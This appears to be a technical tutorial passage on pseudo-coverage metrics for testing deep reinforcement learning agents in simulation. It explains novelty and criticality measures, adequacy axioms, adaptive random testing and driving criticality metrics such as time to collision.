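# Pseudo-coverage metrics for testing deep reinforcement learning agents in simulation

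## What does it mean to cover the behaviour of a learned agent?

Pseudo-coverage metrics score testing so that higher is better, but they have no meaningful 100%. Engineers use them to judge and guide the testing of systems that can face far more situations than anyone could run. Deep reinforcement learning produces such systems by training a neural network, through trial and error, to choose actions in each situation so as to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The agent is the trained network together with its way of choosing actions. Researchers have trained agents to play board games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Where a wrong action could injure someone, they have good reason to look for failures in a simulator first.

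Cart-pole is a small environment that shows all the parts of such a test. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) cites a review of the field in which twelve papers tested agents on cart-pole, more than on any other environment the paper lists. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent keeps the pole up by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. At every step the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, the specification (Farama Foundation, *Cart Pole*) ends an episode (one simulated run) when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise the episode stops after 500 steps. The agent earns one point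 of reward per step.

A test case is the simulator's starting configuration and random seed. By default, the cart-pole simulator draws each of the four starting numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, but the tester can set other bounds. Lin and colleagues let the cart start up to 0.9 units off centre and moving at up to 0.3 units per second, with the pole leaning up to 3°. They change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. An automatic check marks the agent as failing if the pole or the cart leaves its limits before step 500, and as passing otherwise. A test set is all the test cases that a tester has run on an agent, with the episodes they produced.

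A well-trained agent rarely fails. One cart-pole agent that Lin and colleagues trained failed 226 of 100,000 random tests. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 random tests would have about an 80% chance of seeing no failures. The agent might be sound, or the tests might be too few and too alike. Coverage measures are meant to help with the second possibility.

### Coverage with a list

Coverage is older than learned agents, and chip designers rely on it heavily. Yoav Hollander explained it with an example in the Foretellix blog post *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016). A tester has to check an arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. These 66 bits of input allow about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the tester can run only one million simulations.

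Drawing the inputs uniformly at random would waste most of the million runs. The chance that even one of them includes an operand equal to zero is about 1 in 2,100, and zero is an obvious place for a division circuit to go wrong. Hollander's tester instead lists groups of inputs that might behave differently: zero, the largest and smallest integers, small and big negative numbers, small and big positive ones, and arbitrary 32-bit numbers. Combining these eight groups for each operand with the four operations gives 256 buckets, with almost 4,000 runs each. The tester can add more buckets by knowing the design. If the unit multiplies by table lookup when both operands are below 64 and by a slower method otherwise, the tester adds buckets for 63, 64 and 65, where an off-by-one error would show.

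Hollander compares the design to a box of sand, its bugs to stones scattered unevenly through the sand, and each run to an arrow shot into the box. A tester who suspects two small corners might shoot 30% of the arrows into each and 40% everywhere else. The buckets record such hunches. One run in a bucket seldom finds every bug there, so each run in the "small negative" bucket uses a new small negative number.

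Bucket coverage is the share of a predefined list of items that the tests have reached. It has two main variants. In implementation coverage, the items come from the thing under test, such as lines of source code, which are reached when the tests execute them. In functional coverage, the tester lists the attributes, and combinations of attributes, that the tests should reach.

Code coverage and functional coverage can each miss problems. Hollander points out that tests can execute every line of a program in which someone forgot to implement half the functionality. A functional list would expose the omission, provided that the tester thought of the missing functions. Sometimes a bug turns up in a place that no bucket described. The tester then adds buckets, and the score drops although the tests haven't changed. Even a score of 100% therefore means only that the tests covered everything on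 a list, which may be a poor one.

### Coverage without a hundred per cent

Neither kind of list is easy to apply to a learned agent. The program that runs a simple neural network executes the same lines at every step, whatever the agent observes, so one episode can reach 100% line coverage. A functional list is possible, but someone has to decide what belongs on it.

In Foretellix's *Machine Learning for Coverage Maximization* (2016), Hollander defined pseudo-coverage as the kind of coverage for which "more is better" but which does not sum up to 100%. He gave three examples. Novelty coverage measures how far each new sample is from all previous ones, by some chosen metric. Criticality coverage measures how close the system comes to some "danger state". Known-bug proximity measures how close the tests come to triggering a known bug. In cart-pole, a start at the right end of the permitted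 range would be novel if all earlier starts were on the left. An episode in which the pole leaned to 11° and recovered would be critical. A start close to one from which the agent has already failed would count towards known-bug proximity.

Pseudo-coverage has no equivalent of 100% coverage, because there is no list of items to test and so no value at which the tester could say that none remain. A criticality score can have a maximum, which an episode of cart-pole would reach when the pole passes 12°. But reaching it means only that the episode ended in failure, and the rest of the testing still has to be done.

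*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) applies the distinction to learned agents with slight changes. It drops proximity to known bugs and counts a new sample as novel if it is sufficiently far from the current ones, which suggests a threshold rather than Hollander's distance. It defines criticality as closeness to the terminal state, the state in which an episode ends. In cart-pole this makes little difference, since the terminal states are the ones in which the pole has fallen or the cart has gone too far. In mountain car, however, a car has to rock its way out of a valley to a flag, and the episode ends when it gets there, so closeness to the terminal state would mean closeness to success. Hollander's wording is safer because the tester has to specify the danger.

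Kusari gives three reasons why coverage is hard to assess in this setting, but they are not equally strong for someone testing a finished agent. The simulator generates the data while the agent trains, so there is no fixed data set to inspect and nobody knows beforehand how far the visited states will extend. This is mostly a problem during training. Once the network's weights are fixed, a tester can generate as many episodes as the budget allows. However, the tester still chooses only the start of each episode, and the agent's actions help determine which states follow.

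The next difficulty is the lack of an explicit model or functional requirements. Kusari is referring to model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from experience without a description of how its environment works. The point about requirements is too broad for cart-pole, where the agent must keep the pole within 12° and the cart within 2.4 units for 500 steps. But this requirement isn't broken down into parts that a tester can check off, like the four operations of the arithmetic unit.

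The size of the state space is the hardest of the three to deal with. Kusari uses "state space" to mean all the situations that the simulated world can be in, and for most tasks it is continuous and has many dimensions. Dividing each of cart-pole's four variables into ten intervals would make 10,000 cells, which is manageable. Kusari's other environment is a simulated highway, where each vehicle has two numbers for position, two for velocity, and a marker for whether it is present. Five vehicles have twenty position and velocity numbers in total, and dividing each into ten intervals makes 10²⁰ cells, which is more than the number of possible inputs to the arithmetic unit.

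Even in cart-pole the cells are hard to count. The specification sets no upper limit on either velocity, so the tester must choose a cut-off to get a total, and some cells inside the cut-off may be unreachable for any agent. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) described the same problem in ordinary programs. If tests have exercised 80% of a program's branches, the tester does not know whether to look for inputs that reach the other 20% or to stop because no input can reach them, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Kusari responded with Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC), which projects the visited states onto two dimensions and reports the share of grid cells they occupy.

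### Three spaces in which to count

Kusari counts states, but a tester could instead count starting configurations or behaviours. The scenario parameter space is the set of all starting configurations the tester can choose. The state space is the set of all situations that can arise during an episode. The behaviour space describes what the agent did in an episode, either by its whole trajectory or by a few summary features, such as how long the episode lasted and how far the cart travelled. In cart-pole, the scenario parameter space and the state space are easy to confuse because the same four variables describe both the start and every later moment. Lin and colleagues warn against this confusion, since their test case is a starting configuration, whereas the agent's input is the state it observes at each step.

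Suppose a tester runs a well-trained agent for a thousand episodes, with starts spread evenly over the ranges that Lin and colleagues use. This test set is a broad sample of starting configurations but probably a much narrower sample of states. A good agent steadies the pole and the cart early on, so most of the half a million states in those episodes would lie in a small region around the upright pole. The starts do little to widen this region because they extend only to 0.9 units of position and 3° of lean. The limits are 2.4 units and 12°, so the starts span about 9% of the permitted area in those two variables.

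The same test set can occupy a single point in behaviour space. If every episode passes and the tester describes each one by the number of steps it lasted, all thousand descriptions will be 500. Lin and colleagues observed that all successful cart-pole tests return the same reward, so reward alone gives no guidance to a test generator (a program that chooses the next test case from the results of earlier ones). A richer description, such as the largest angle the pole reached, would distinguish the episodes again. With a badly trained agent, the opposite may well happen. From almost identical starts, the pole might fall to the left after thirty steps or to the right after two hundred, and the test set would be narrow in its starts but varied in its states and behaviour.

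A claim of high coverage therefore means little until the tester says which space was covered. The choice of space also depends on the purpose of the test. Starting configurations are the easiest to spread tests over, because the tester sets them directly, but the agent fails in the states that follow.

### Three checks on a score

Some faults in a coverage score show up with a pencil and two or three test cases, before anyone runs an agent.

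Adding a test should not lower the score, because the tester loses nothing by running one more episode. The average distance between tests, a possible measure of variety, breaks this rule. For example, two cart-pole starts at positions 0 and 0.8 are 0.8 apart, and adding a start at 0.4 lowers the average to 0.53. The drop that Hollander describes when a tester defines new buckets does not break the rule, because it comes from changing the list of buckets rather than adding a test.

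Repeating a test exactly should not raise the score. If the simulation is reproducible, the same agent, simulator, start and seed produce the same episode. Hollander warns that if a score gives credit for repeated hits, a tester could improve it by rerunning one lucky seed many times, which is clearly useless. Summing the distances between pairs of tests instead of averaging them has this problem. With starts at 0 and 0.8, the sum is 0.8, and repeating the test at 0 doubles it to 1.6.

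Changing a variable's unit should not change how test sets rank by diversity. By plain distance, two cart-pole starts that differ only in position, by 0.5 units, are further apart than two that differ only in the pole's angle, by 0.05 radians. If the angle is measured in degrees, the second pair is 2.9 apart and the order flips, though the physical states are the same. Dividing each variable by its permitted range removes the dependence on units, but the tester still has to choose the range. Lin and colleagues compare the diversity of test sets only under identical normalisation and within a single environment.

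These checks resemble parts of the classical theory of test adequacy, which concerns when a test set is good enough. Weyuker proposed eight axioms for any rule for deciding whether testing may stop. Four of them are simple enough to apply to almost any system. Every program must have an adequate test set. At least one program must have an adequate test set that doesn't include every input. An adequate test set must stay adequate when the tester adds to it, a property she called monotonicity. The empty test set is never adequate. The check on added tests applies monotonicity to a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

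Weyuker's system needs no axiom for the check on repeats, because she defines a test set as a mathematical set, in which a repeated input counts once. A score that a program computes from a log of episodes can count a repeated episode more than once. The closest property to the check on units is one that Weyuker later added in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* (1988). *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) summarises it as the requirement that a test set is adequate for a program if and only if it is adequate for the same program with its variables systematically renamed. Changing units is similar to renaming variables because both units and names are conventions.

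Weyuker's other four axioms concern the text of programs and fit learned agents less well. One requires that two programs that compute the same function may need different tests. A measure based only on states or behaviour cannot satisfy this axiom, because two agents that act identically everywhere produce the same episodes and get the same score, however different their networks are.

Weyuker also defined adequacy independently of whether the program passes its tests. If adequacy required the program to pass every test, adding one failing test would make an adequate test set inadequate, which would violate monotonicity. Adequacy in her sense describes how well someone has tested the program, so a badly flawed agent can have an adequate test set.

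Pseudo-coverage differs from the classical theory in that no score represents exhaustive testing, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the testing is done. Weyuker's axioms apply to criteria that judge a test set adequate or inadequate. Zhu and colleagues describe a second family of axioms for criteria that score a test set between 0 and 1, with 0 for the empty set and 1 for exhaustive testing.

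A measure can pass these checks and still be a poor one. Zhu and colleagues cite several critics who doubted whether axioms of this kind could usefully compare criteria, since Weyuker's failed to tell most of them apart. The same doubt applies here. The number of distinct test cases passes the checks, because it never falls when the tester adds a case, is unaffected by exact repeats and does not depend on units. Yet a thousand cart-pole starts that differ only in the sixth decimal place would score as high as a thousand spread along the track.

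## How is the novelty of a test measured?

A novelty measure depends on how far apart the tests are, unlike a count of distinct test cases. Hollander's definition for Foretellix leaves the tester to choose how to measure the distance between two tests and how to combine many such distances into one number. A single variable is enough to show what can go wrong when combining distances, so we begin with that simpler case.

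### Distance to earlier tests

The simplest choice is the distance to the nearest earlier test. If E is the set of tests already run and d(x, e) is the distance between a new test x and an earlier test e, then

novelty(x) = the minimum of d(x, e) over all e in E.

Suppose a test is a number from 0 to 1, such as a cart's starting position on a rescaled track, and the tester has already run 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Lin and colleagues use these four points to explain their test generator. A new test at 0.5 has novelty 0.2, because its nearest neighbours, 0.3 and 0.7, are both 0.2 away. A test at 1.0 has novelty 0.3, because its nearest neighbour, 0.7, is 0.3 away. The test at 1.0 is more novel, even though the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 is wider, because it has a neighbour on only one side.

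A generator that always picks the most novel start therefore picks starts at the edges of the range early. That helps in cart-pole, where the hardest starts are furthest from balance. In mountain car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest starts to be in the middle of the range, so they remapped their tests to try the middle first.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, averaged over several neighbours instead. If μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest earlier samples, then

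ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k.

Novelty search was developed to train agents, not to test them. It evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze by selecting the networks whose robots ended up far from where earlier robots had ended. It solved the harder of two mazes, where dead ends lead close to the goal, in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40.

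Averaging can change which test ranks higher. By nearest distance, a test at 0.85 scores 0.15, below the 0.2 for the test at 0.5. With k = 2, the test at 0.85 scores 0.35 and ranks higher, because its second neighbour is 0.55 away. Averaging can also give an exact repeat a score above zero. A second test at 0.7 is at distance 0 from the first and 0.4 from the test at 0.3, so it scores 0.2, the same as the new test at 0.5.

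Lin and colleagues measure the diversity of 10,000 tests with an entropy estimate, which rises with the logarithm of each test's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The choice of k can greatly affect the result. In Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose starting state is described by 47 numbers, tests from a generator called MDPFuzz scored 54.7 below random tests with k = 5, but only 0.5 below with k = 20. These differences imply that an MDPFuzz test's fifth-nearest neighbour was typically about a third as far away as a random test's, while its twentieth-nearest was almost equally far. MDPFuzz seems to have produced its tests in tight groups of fewer than about twenty, which lower the estimate substantially only when k is small.

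The tester also has to choose which earlier tests to compare a new test with. Lehman and Stanley compare each new network with the current population and with an archive of past networks that were novel when they appeared. When they capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. A cap is riskier for a coverage score, since a test can count as new once a matching test has been removed from the archive. Something similar may happen even without a cap, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that the search moves into unexplored areas first and then back into explored ones, because the areas are never equally dense.

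### From one test to a test set

A whole test set can be scored by adding up the novelty each test had when it was run, but the total depends on the order of the tests. The first test scores 0 because it has no predecessors. Running 0, then 1, then 0.5 gives 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while running the same tests in the order 0, 0.5, 1 gives 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A larger set can also score lower than a part of it. The five tests 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, run in ascending order, total 1.0, which is less than the 1.5 that three of them scored in the first example.

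The total has no upper limit either. Suppose a tester starts with 0 and 1, for a score of 1, and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of every gap. The first round adds one test with novelty 1/2, the second adds two with novelty 1/4 each, and the third adds four with novelty 1/8 each. Every round adds 1/2 to the total, so after m rounds, or 2ᵐ + 1 tests, the total is 1 + m/2. It reaches 6 after 1,025 tests and 11 after 1,048,577.

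All of these tests lie between 0 and 1, so the total has no upper bound because of the formula, not the size of the space. Squaring the distances, as Lehman and Stanley do, is enough to give it one here. The rounds then add 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so the total never passes 1.5. But 1.5 can't meaningfully be treated as 100% coverage, because a tester who ran the same tests in order from 0 to 1 would get a total well below it.

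Scoring the set only once it is complete removes the dependence on order. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists one such measure, the sum of each test's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set. However, adding a test can lower this sum. For example, tests at 0 and 1 score 1 + 1 = 2, and adding a test at 0.5 lowers the score to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Another approach is to count only tests that are far enough apart. The tester sets a threshold τ, accepts a new test if its distance to every accepted test is greater than τ, and reports the number accepted. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) used this rule in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where the learned agents were the testers and a game map 500 metres long and wide was under test. An agent's position counted as new if it was more than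 5 metres from every accepted position. They chose 5 metres by experiment, because a smaller threshold makes the list of accepted positions long and slow to search, and a larger one gives the agents too few rewards to learn from.

Gordillo and colleagues estimated that the list could grow to 25,000 positions and called this 100%. Their agents took about 24 hours to reach 90%. But the number of positions the list can hold depends on which are added first. On the interval from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.3, tests at 0.25 and 0.75 leave no room for a third, since every other point is within 0.3 of one of them. Four tests fit if they are placed at 0, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.93, since each is more than 0.3 from the next.

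Counting grid cells avoids this problem. The tester divides the space into cells in advance and reports

occupied cells / all cells.

With ten equal cells on the interval, the tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 occupy 40% of the cells. A new test at either 0.5 or 1.0 would add one cell, so the two count as equally novel. The grid also exaggerates differences at cell borders, since tests at 0.399 and 0.401 occupy two cells while tests at 0.31 and 0.39, which are farther apart, occupy one. This measure is strictly bucket coverage, because the full list of cells is known. It becomes pseudo-coverage when nobody knows which cells the agent can reach. Approximate Pseudo-Coverage is a cell count of this type.

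The last measure looks at what the tests have missed. *Dispersion definition*, a page from a textbook on robot motion planning, defines the dispersion of a test set T in a space X as

δ(T) = the maximum, over all x in X, of the distance from x to the nearest test in T.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty ball, cut off at the edge of the space. For the four tests it is 0.3, because the point 1.0 is 0.3 from the nearest test. Adding a test at 1.0 lowers it to 0.2. Adding one at 0.5 instead leaves it at 0.3, because the gap at the right edge remains, so a sensible test may not change the score. Lower dispersion is better, and under repeated halving it falls towards 0 while summed novelty grows without limit.

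Huang and colleagues use "dispersion" differently, to mean the largest distance between any test and the test nearest to it. This report uses the textbook's definition. Two tests at 0 and 0.01 have a dispersion of 0.99 by that definition, but 0.01 by Huang and colleagues'.

The table shows the results of the checks on added and repeated tests for each measure, and whether the order of the tests matters. An added test here is one run after all the others.

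| Measure | Can adding a test make it worse? | Can repeating a test improve it? | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances to the nearest earlier test | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of mean distances to the k nearest, k ≥ 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of nearest-neighbour distances in the finished set | Yes | No | No |
| Number of tests accepted above a threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Share of occupied grid cells | No | No | No |
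| Dispersion | No | No | No |

Changing a variable's units does not affect any distance-based measure once the tester has scaled each variable by a fixed physical range. It also does not affect the cell count as long as the cells keep the same physical borders.

### Adaptive random testing

Spreading tests out takes effort and is only worthwhile if failures have some structure. Adaptive random testing, a family of methods dating from 2001, is based on the assumption that they do. In the original version, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the tester runs one random test and then draws a set of random candidates, usually ten. The tester measures each candidate's distance to the nearest test already run, runs the candidate with the largest distance, and repeats the procedure until a test fails.

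The assumption is that the inputs that make a program fail cluster into contiguous regions. If so, the inputs that pass also cluster, and the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too. A test far from all the tests that have already passed therefore has a better chance of failing. Researchers classify failure patterns as blocks, strips or scattered single points. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier studies of ordinary programs found blocks and strips more often than points.

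Dispersion, δ(T), makes the argument precise. If the failures fill a ball with a radius greater than δ(T), at least one test must land inside it. Suppose that all the failures of the cart-pole agent that failed 226 of 100,000 random tests formed a single axis-aligned cube in the four starting variables. The cube would span about 22% of each variable's range. A regular grid of 625 tests, with five values per variable, would always hit the cube, while 625 random tests would miss it about 24% of the time. If the failures were isolated points scattered at random, the grid would have no advantage.

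A long, narrow strip can lie between well-spread tests without containing any of them, because no large ball fits inside it. *Quasi-Monte-Carlo Methods and the Dispersion of Point Sequences* (Rote and Tichy, 1996) surveys versions of dispersion in which the empty shape may be a rectangle or a triangle instead of a ball. A tester who expects such strips could look for the largest empty rectangle.

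The assumption seems to hold partly for learned agents. Lin and colleagues trained agents for cart-pole, lunar lander (landing a spacecraft) and mountain car, using eight training algorithms in all. They found blocks of failures around the starting states they had expected to be hard, but also isolated failures elsewhere.

The main objection to adaptive random testing is the time it takes to calculate distances between test cases. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults. On a small program that classifies triangles, plain random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when they ignored the time and compared test sets of equal size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. *Testing insights*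 (2011), a blog post by the researchers behind the testing tool AutoTest, cites the paper and rejects any conclusion drawn from artificial faults. Artificial faults may indeed misrepresent how often failures cluster, but calculating distances takes just as long when the faults are real.

The time spent calculating distances matters less for a simulated agent, because the tests themselves are slow. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a random test took about 0.03 seconds in cart-pole and 0.3 seconds in Humanoid. With ten candidates per test, choosing 1,000 tests requires about five million distance calculations, which take little time compared with running the tests, which takes half a minute in cart-pole and five minutes in Humanoid. But the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of tests, reaching 50 billion for 100,000 tests. Huang and colleagues recommend the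 method when generating a test takes much less time than setting it up and running it.

### Choosing the space and the distance

All the formulas above need a distance between two tests, which the tester must choose. In practice, this choice can matter more than the choice of formula.

A distance should be large where the agent might behave differently. Several standard string distances fail to do this in an example from Huang and colleagues, in which a program checks whether a string is a valid date. The distances put 2019-01-31 and 2019-01-3X close together and 1998-12-24 far away, but 2019-01-3X is the only invalid date, so it is the most likely to trigger different behaviour.

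Lehman and Stanley tried replacing each robot's exact end position with a less detailed description. When they used a cell in a grid, only the two coarsest grids, with 4 and 16 cells, slowed the search much. When they used the robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A coarse grid gives the same description only to robots that end near each other, but distance can also give the same description to a robot stuck in a dead end and one halfway along the right path, which the search has to distinguish.

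Too large a space can also make the measure less useful. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could reach new places by wandering across the empty area outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A space can also leave out relevant information. Gordillo and colleagues recorded only the agent's position. If their game had contained a wall that gave way only when a player ran into it at full speed, the wall would have counted as covered once an agent had walked up to it.

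Trajectories raise a further problem, because episodes end at different times. Suppose that a pole's angle grows steadily from 0° to 12°, over 30 steps in one episode and over 200 in another, and that the tester adds up the differences in angle at each step. There are several ways to line the episodes up:

- The tester can compare only the first 30 steps, which gives a total of about 160 degrees.
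- The tester can repeat the last state of the shorter episode until both have 200 steps, which gives about 1,020 degrees.
- The tester can take the same number of evenly spaced samples from each episode, which gives 0, because both poles fall along the same path at different speeds.

When Lehman and Stanley evolved a walking robot, they recorded its position once a second for 15 seconds, and if it fell, they repeated the position where it fell for the remaining samples. The distance between two robots that fell early therefore depends mostly on where they fell. That suits a search for robots that walk far, but a tester who wants to know how an agent loses its balance might prefer to compare the last second before each fall.

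Even after units are removed, the choice of scale can change which pair of tests is further apart. For example, one pair of cart-pole starts might differ by 0.5 units in position and another by 1.8° in angle. Dividing by the ranges of starts that Lin and colleagues allow gives distances of 0.28 and 0.30, so the second pair is further apart. Dividing by the ranges between the limits at which an episode ends gives 0.10 and 0.075, so the first pair is further apart. Both choices are defensible, because the starting ranges suit a measure of starts and the failure limits suit a measure of the states that follow.

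Taking the range from the tests themselves is riskier, because the range can change when the tester adds a test. The tests 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 occupy five of ten equal cells between the smallest and the largest value. Adding a test at 10 makes the cells ten times as wide, and the six tests then occupy only three, so a measure that passed the check on added tests now fails it.

### Distances in many dimensions

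Covering a space gets harder very quickly as the number of variables grows. *Dispersion bounds* (LaValle, 2020) shows that the dispersion of k well-spread tests in n dimensions shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/n). Halving the largest gap therefore takes 2ⁿ times as many tests, which is twice as many for one variable, 16 times as many for cart-pole's four starting variables, and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ times as many for Humanoid's 47. Locating the largest gap means finding the point furthest from all existing tests, which Lin and colleagues note is NP-hard in high dimensions. Their generator therefore works through the variables one at a time.

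Distances between random tests become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points on the interval from 0 to 1 are 0.33 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In a 47-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average is about 2.8 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24. Nearly every random test is therefore about equally far from every other, and a ranking by novelty depends on differences that are small compared with the distances themselves.

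When the state has many dimensions, several of the measures become little more than a count of tests. For evenly spread tests in n dimensions, doubling their number multiplies summed novelty by about 2^(1−1/n), which is 1.68 for cart-pole (n = 4) and 1.97 for Humanoid (n = 47). A grid with ten intervals per variable has 10⁴⁷ cells for Humanoid, so almost every random test lands in a new cell.

A compact cluster of failures also means something different when a test has 47 variables. The Humanoid agent that Lin and colleagues trained failed 112 of 100,000 random tests. If those failures formed a single cube aligned with the axes, the cube would span about 87% of every variable's range. It would have to include the centre, where the robot starts in its normal standing pose, so one test there would find it. The failures are much more likely to depend on a few of the variables or to lie in several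 corners, and spacing tests evenly over all 47 variables does little to find such regions.

Lehman and Stanley report a seemingly more hopeful result. Novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before when they described each robot by 400 numbers, the coordinates of its position at 200 moments. They suggest that starting with simple networks and gradually adding complexity helped. The 400 numbers are also far from independent, since a robot can't jump across the maze between two samples. Humanoid's 47 starting values can all vary separately, so it may well be the harder case for spreading tests.

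### Randomness that does not matter

Many simulators randomize parts of an episode as it runs. Some of this randomness affects the agent, such as whether another driver brakes, but some may have nothing to do with the task, such as the shapes of the clouds over a simulated road. If the description of a test includes such irrelevant details, every run will look new. Researchers who study exploration call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching static because the picture is always different.

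Irrelevant variables can badly distort a novelty score. Suppose that a test's description has one relevant variable and 20 irrelevant ones, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two runs from the same start with different seeds will typically be about 1.8 apart, while two runs from opposite ends of the relevant variable will be about 2.1 apart. Rerunning one start with new seeds therefore scores almost as well as exploring the whole range, because most of the distance comes from the irrelevant variables. The check on repeated tests doesn't catch this, because a start with a new seed is formally a new test case.

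One remedy is to run every test with the same seed. Lin and colleagues do this after generating their test cases with different seeds, so that episodes differ only because of how they start. However, the tester will miss any failure that needs a different sequence of random events.

Another option is to leave out the irrelevant variables. Lehman and Stanley advise merging dimensions of behaviour that are irrelevant to the objective instead of exploring them. The tester then has to guess beforehand which variables are irrelevant, which is risky with neural networks because an agent that drives by camera may well react to the clouds.

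Where randomness might matter, a tester can first run the same start with, say, twenty seeds. The distances between those runs show how much novelty comes from chance alone, and the tester can set the acceptance threshold above that level. Alternatively, the tester can describe each start by its average over several seeds. This takes several episodes per test and hides starts that fail only occasionally, but a separate automatic check for failure on every run would still catch them.

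## How is the criticality of a test measured?

A criticality metric compares an episode with a danger, whereas a novelty metric compares a test with other tests. Kusari's terminal state is a poor substitute for the "danger state" in Hollander's definition for Foretellix because an episode can end in success, as the mountain car example showed.

The same problem arises in a parking task that Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used as a test environment in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. An episode ends when the car is in its target spot, when it hits a parked vehicle or when time runs out. By Kusari's wording, an agent about to park correctly would be in a highly critical situation. Running out of time is a failure here, but in cart-pole it means the agent kept the pole up to the end. The tester therefore has to sort the possible endings into successes and failures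 and measure closeness to the failures only. A measure based on terminal states would still miss dangers that don't end the episode, such as a car drifting briefly into the oncoming lane.

The crudest measure gives an episode 1 if an accident happened and 0 otherwise. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) list it among several dozen measures in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* and object that it misses near-accidents. For the cart-pole agent that failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, it would give all 99,774 episodes without a failure the same score, whereas a graded measure can show which of them came close to failing.

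### Distance to a limit

In cart-pole, the simplest graded measure is the share of the permitted range that the agent has left. Kusari's version of the environment ends an episode at 2.4 units or 15°, instead of Gymnasium's 12°. If xₜ is the cart's position and θₜ the pole's angle at step t, the smallest normalised margin is

margin = the minimum, over all steps t, of min(1 − |xₜ|/2.4, 1 − |θₜ|/15),

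and the criticality of the episode is 1 − margin.

Suppose that in the worst state of one episode, the cart is 1.8 units from the middle and the pole leans 3°. The cart has used 75% of its range and the pole 20%, so the margin is 0.25. In the worst state of another episode, the cart is 0.6 units from the middle and the pole leans 12°. The pole has used 80% of its range, so the margin is 0.20 and the episode is slightly more critical. Gymnasium's limit of 12° would reduce the second margin to 0 and leave the first at 0.25.

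The margin ignores velocity, so it can rank the less dangerous of two states as more critical. Suppose two simulations are in the same two positions, but the cart in the first is moving outwards at 1 unit per second and the pole in the second is swinging back towards the vertical. The pole still has the smaller margin, 0.20 against 0.25, but the cart will hit its limit in 0.6 seconds unless the agent slows it down.

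A measure that takes velocity into account has to look at every step of an episode, not just the one where the cart is furthest from the middle. A cart that turns back before the limit has zero velocity at its furthest point, however fast it was moving before. The most dangerous moment may have come earlier, when the cart was nearer the middle and moving quickly.

### Time to a collision

Road-safety researchers have developed such measures since the 1970s. The best known is time to collision. At time t, for two vehicles whose future positions a motion model predicts,

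The time to collision, TTC(t), is the smallest s ≥ 0 for which the two predicted positions at time t + s coincide, or ∞ if they never do.

When one car follows another and both keep their speed, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. It is 2 seconds for a car 50 metres behind and closing at 25 metres per second, and also for a car 10 metres behind and closing at 5 metres per second.

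However, the first driver is in much more danger. If the car in front keeps its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. That is 6.25 metres per second squared for the first car and 1.25 for the second. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the car can achieve. On a wet road that allows 5 metres per second squared, it is 1.25 for the first car and 0.25 for the second. A value of 1 or more means that braking alone can't prevent the collision.

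Time to collision works well when one car follows another, but much less well at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a model that treats two crossing cars as points will hardly ever predict that they will reach the same place at the same instant. The time to collision is then infinite, even if the cars are about to miss each other by a metre. Modelling the cars at their real size helps somewhat. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the time between one car leaving the shared area and the other entering it, but the tester can calculate it only after the encounter.

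A more cautious option is the worst time to collision, which covers every path that the two cars could physically take. It flags any situation where a collision is possible within the chosen time, so it misses few dangerous situations but also flags many harmless ones. For urban junctions, Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures.

All these measures except post-encroachment time give a value for each moment, and the tester still has to turn the values into one score per episode. Suppose that in one episode the time to collision drops to 0.5 seconds for a fifth of a second, and in another it stays at 1.5 seconds for five seconds. At all other times it is above a chosen threshold of 2 seconds. There are at least three ways to compare the episodes:

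- By the minimum, the first episode is more critical, at 0.5 seconds against 1.5.
- By the time spent below the threshold, the second is more critical, at 5 seconds against 0.2.
- By the shortfall below the threshold, added up over time, the second is again more critical, at 2.5 against 0.3.

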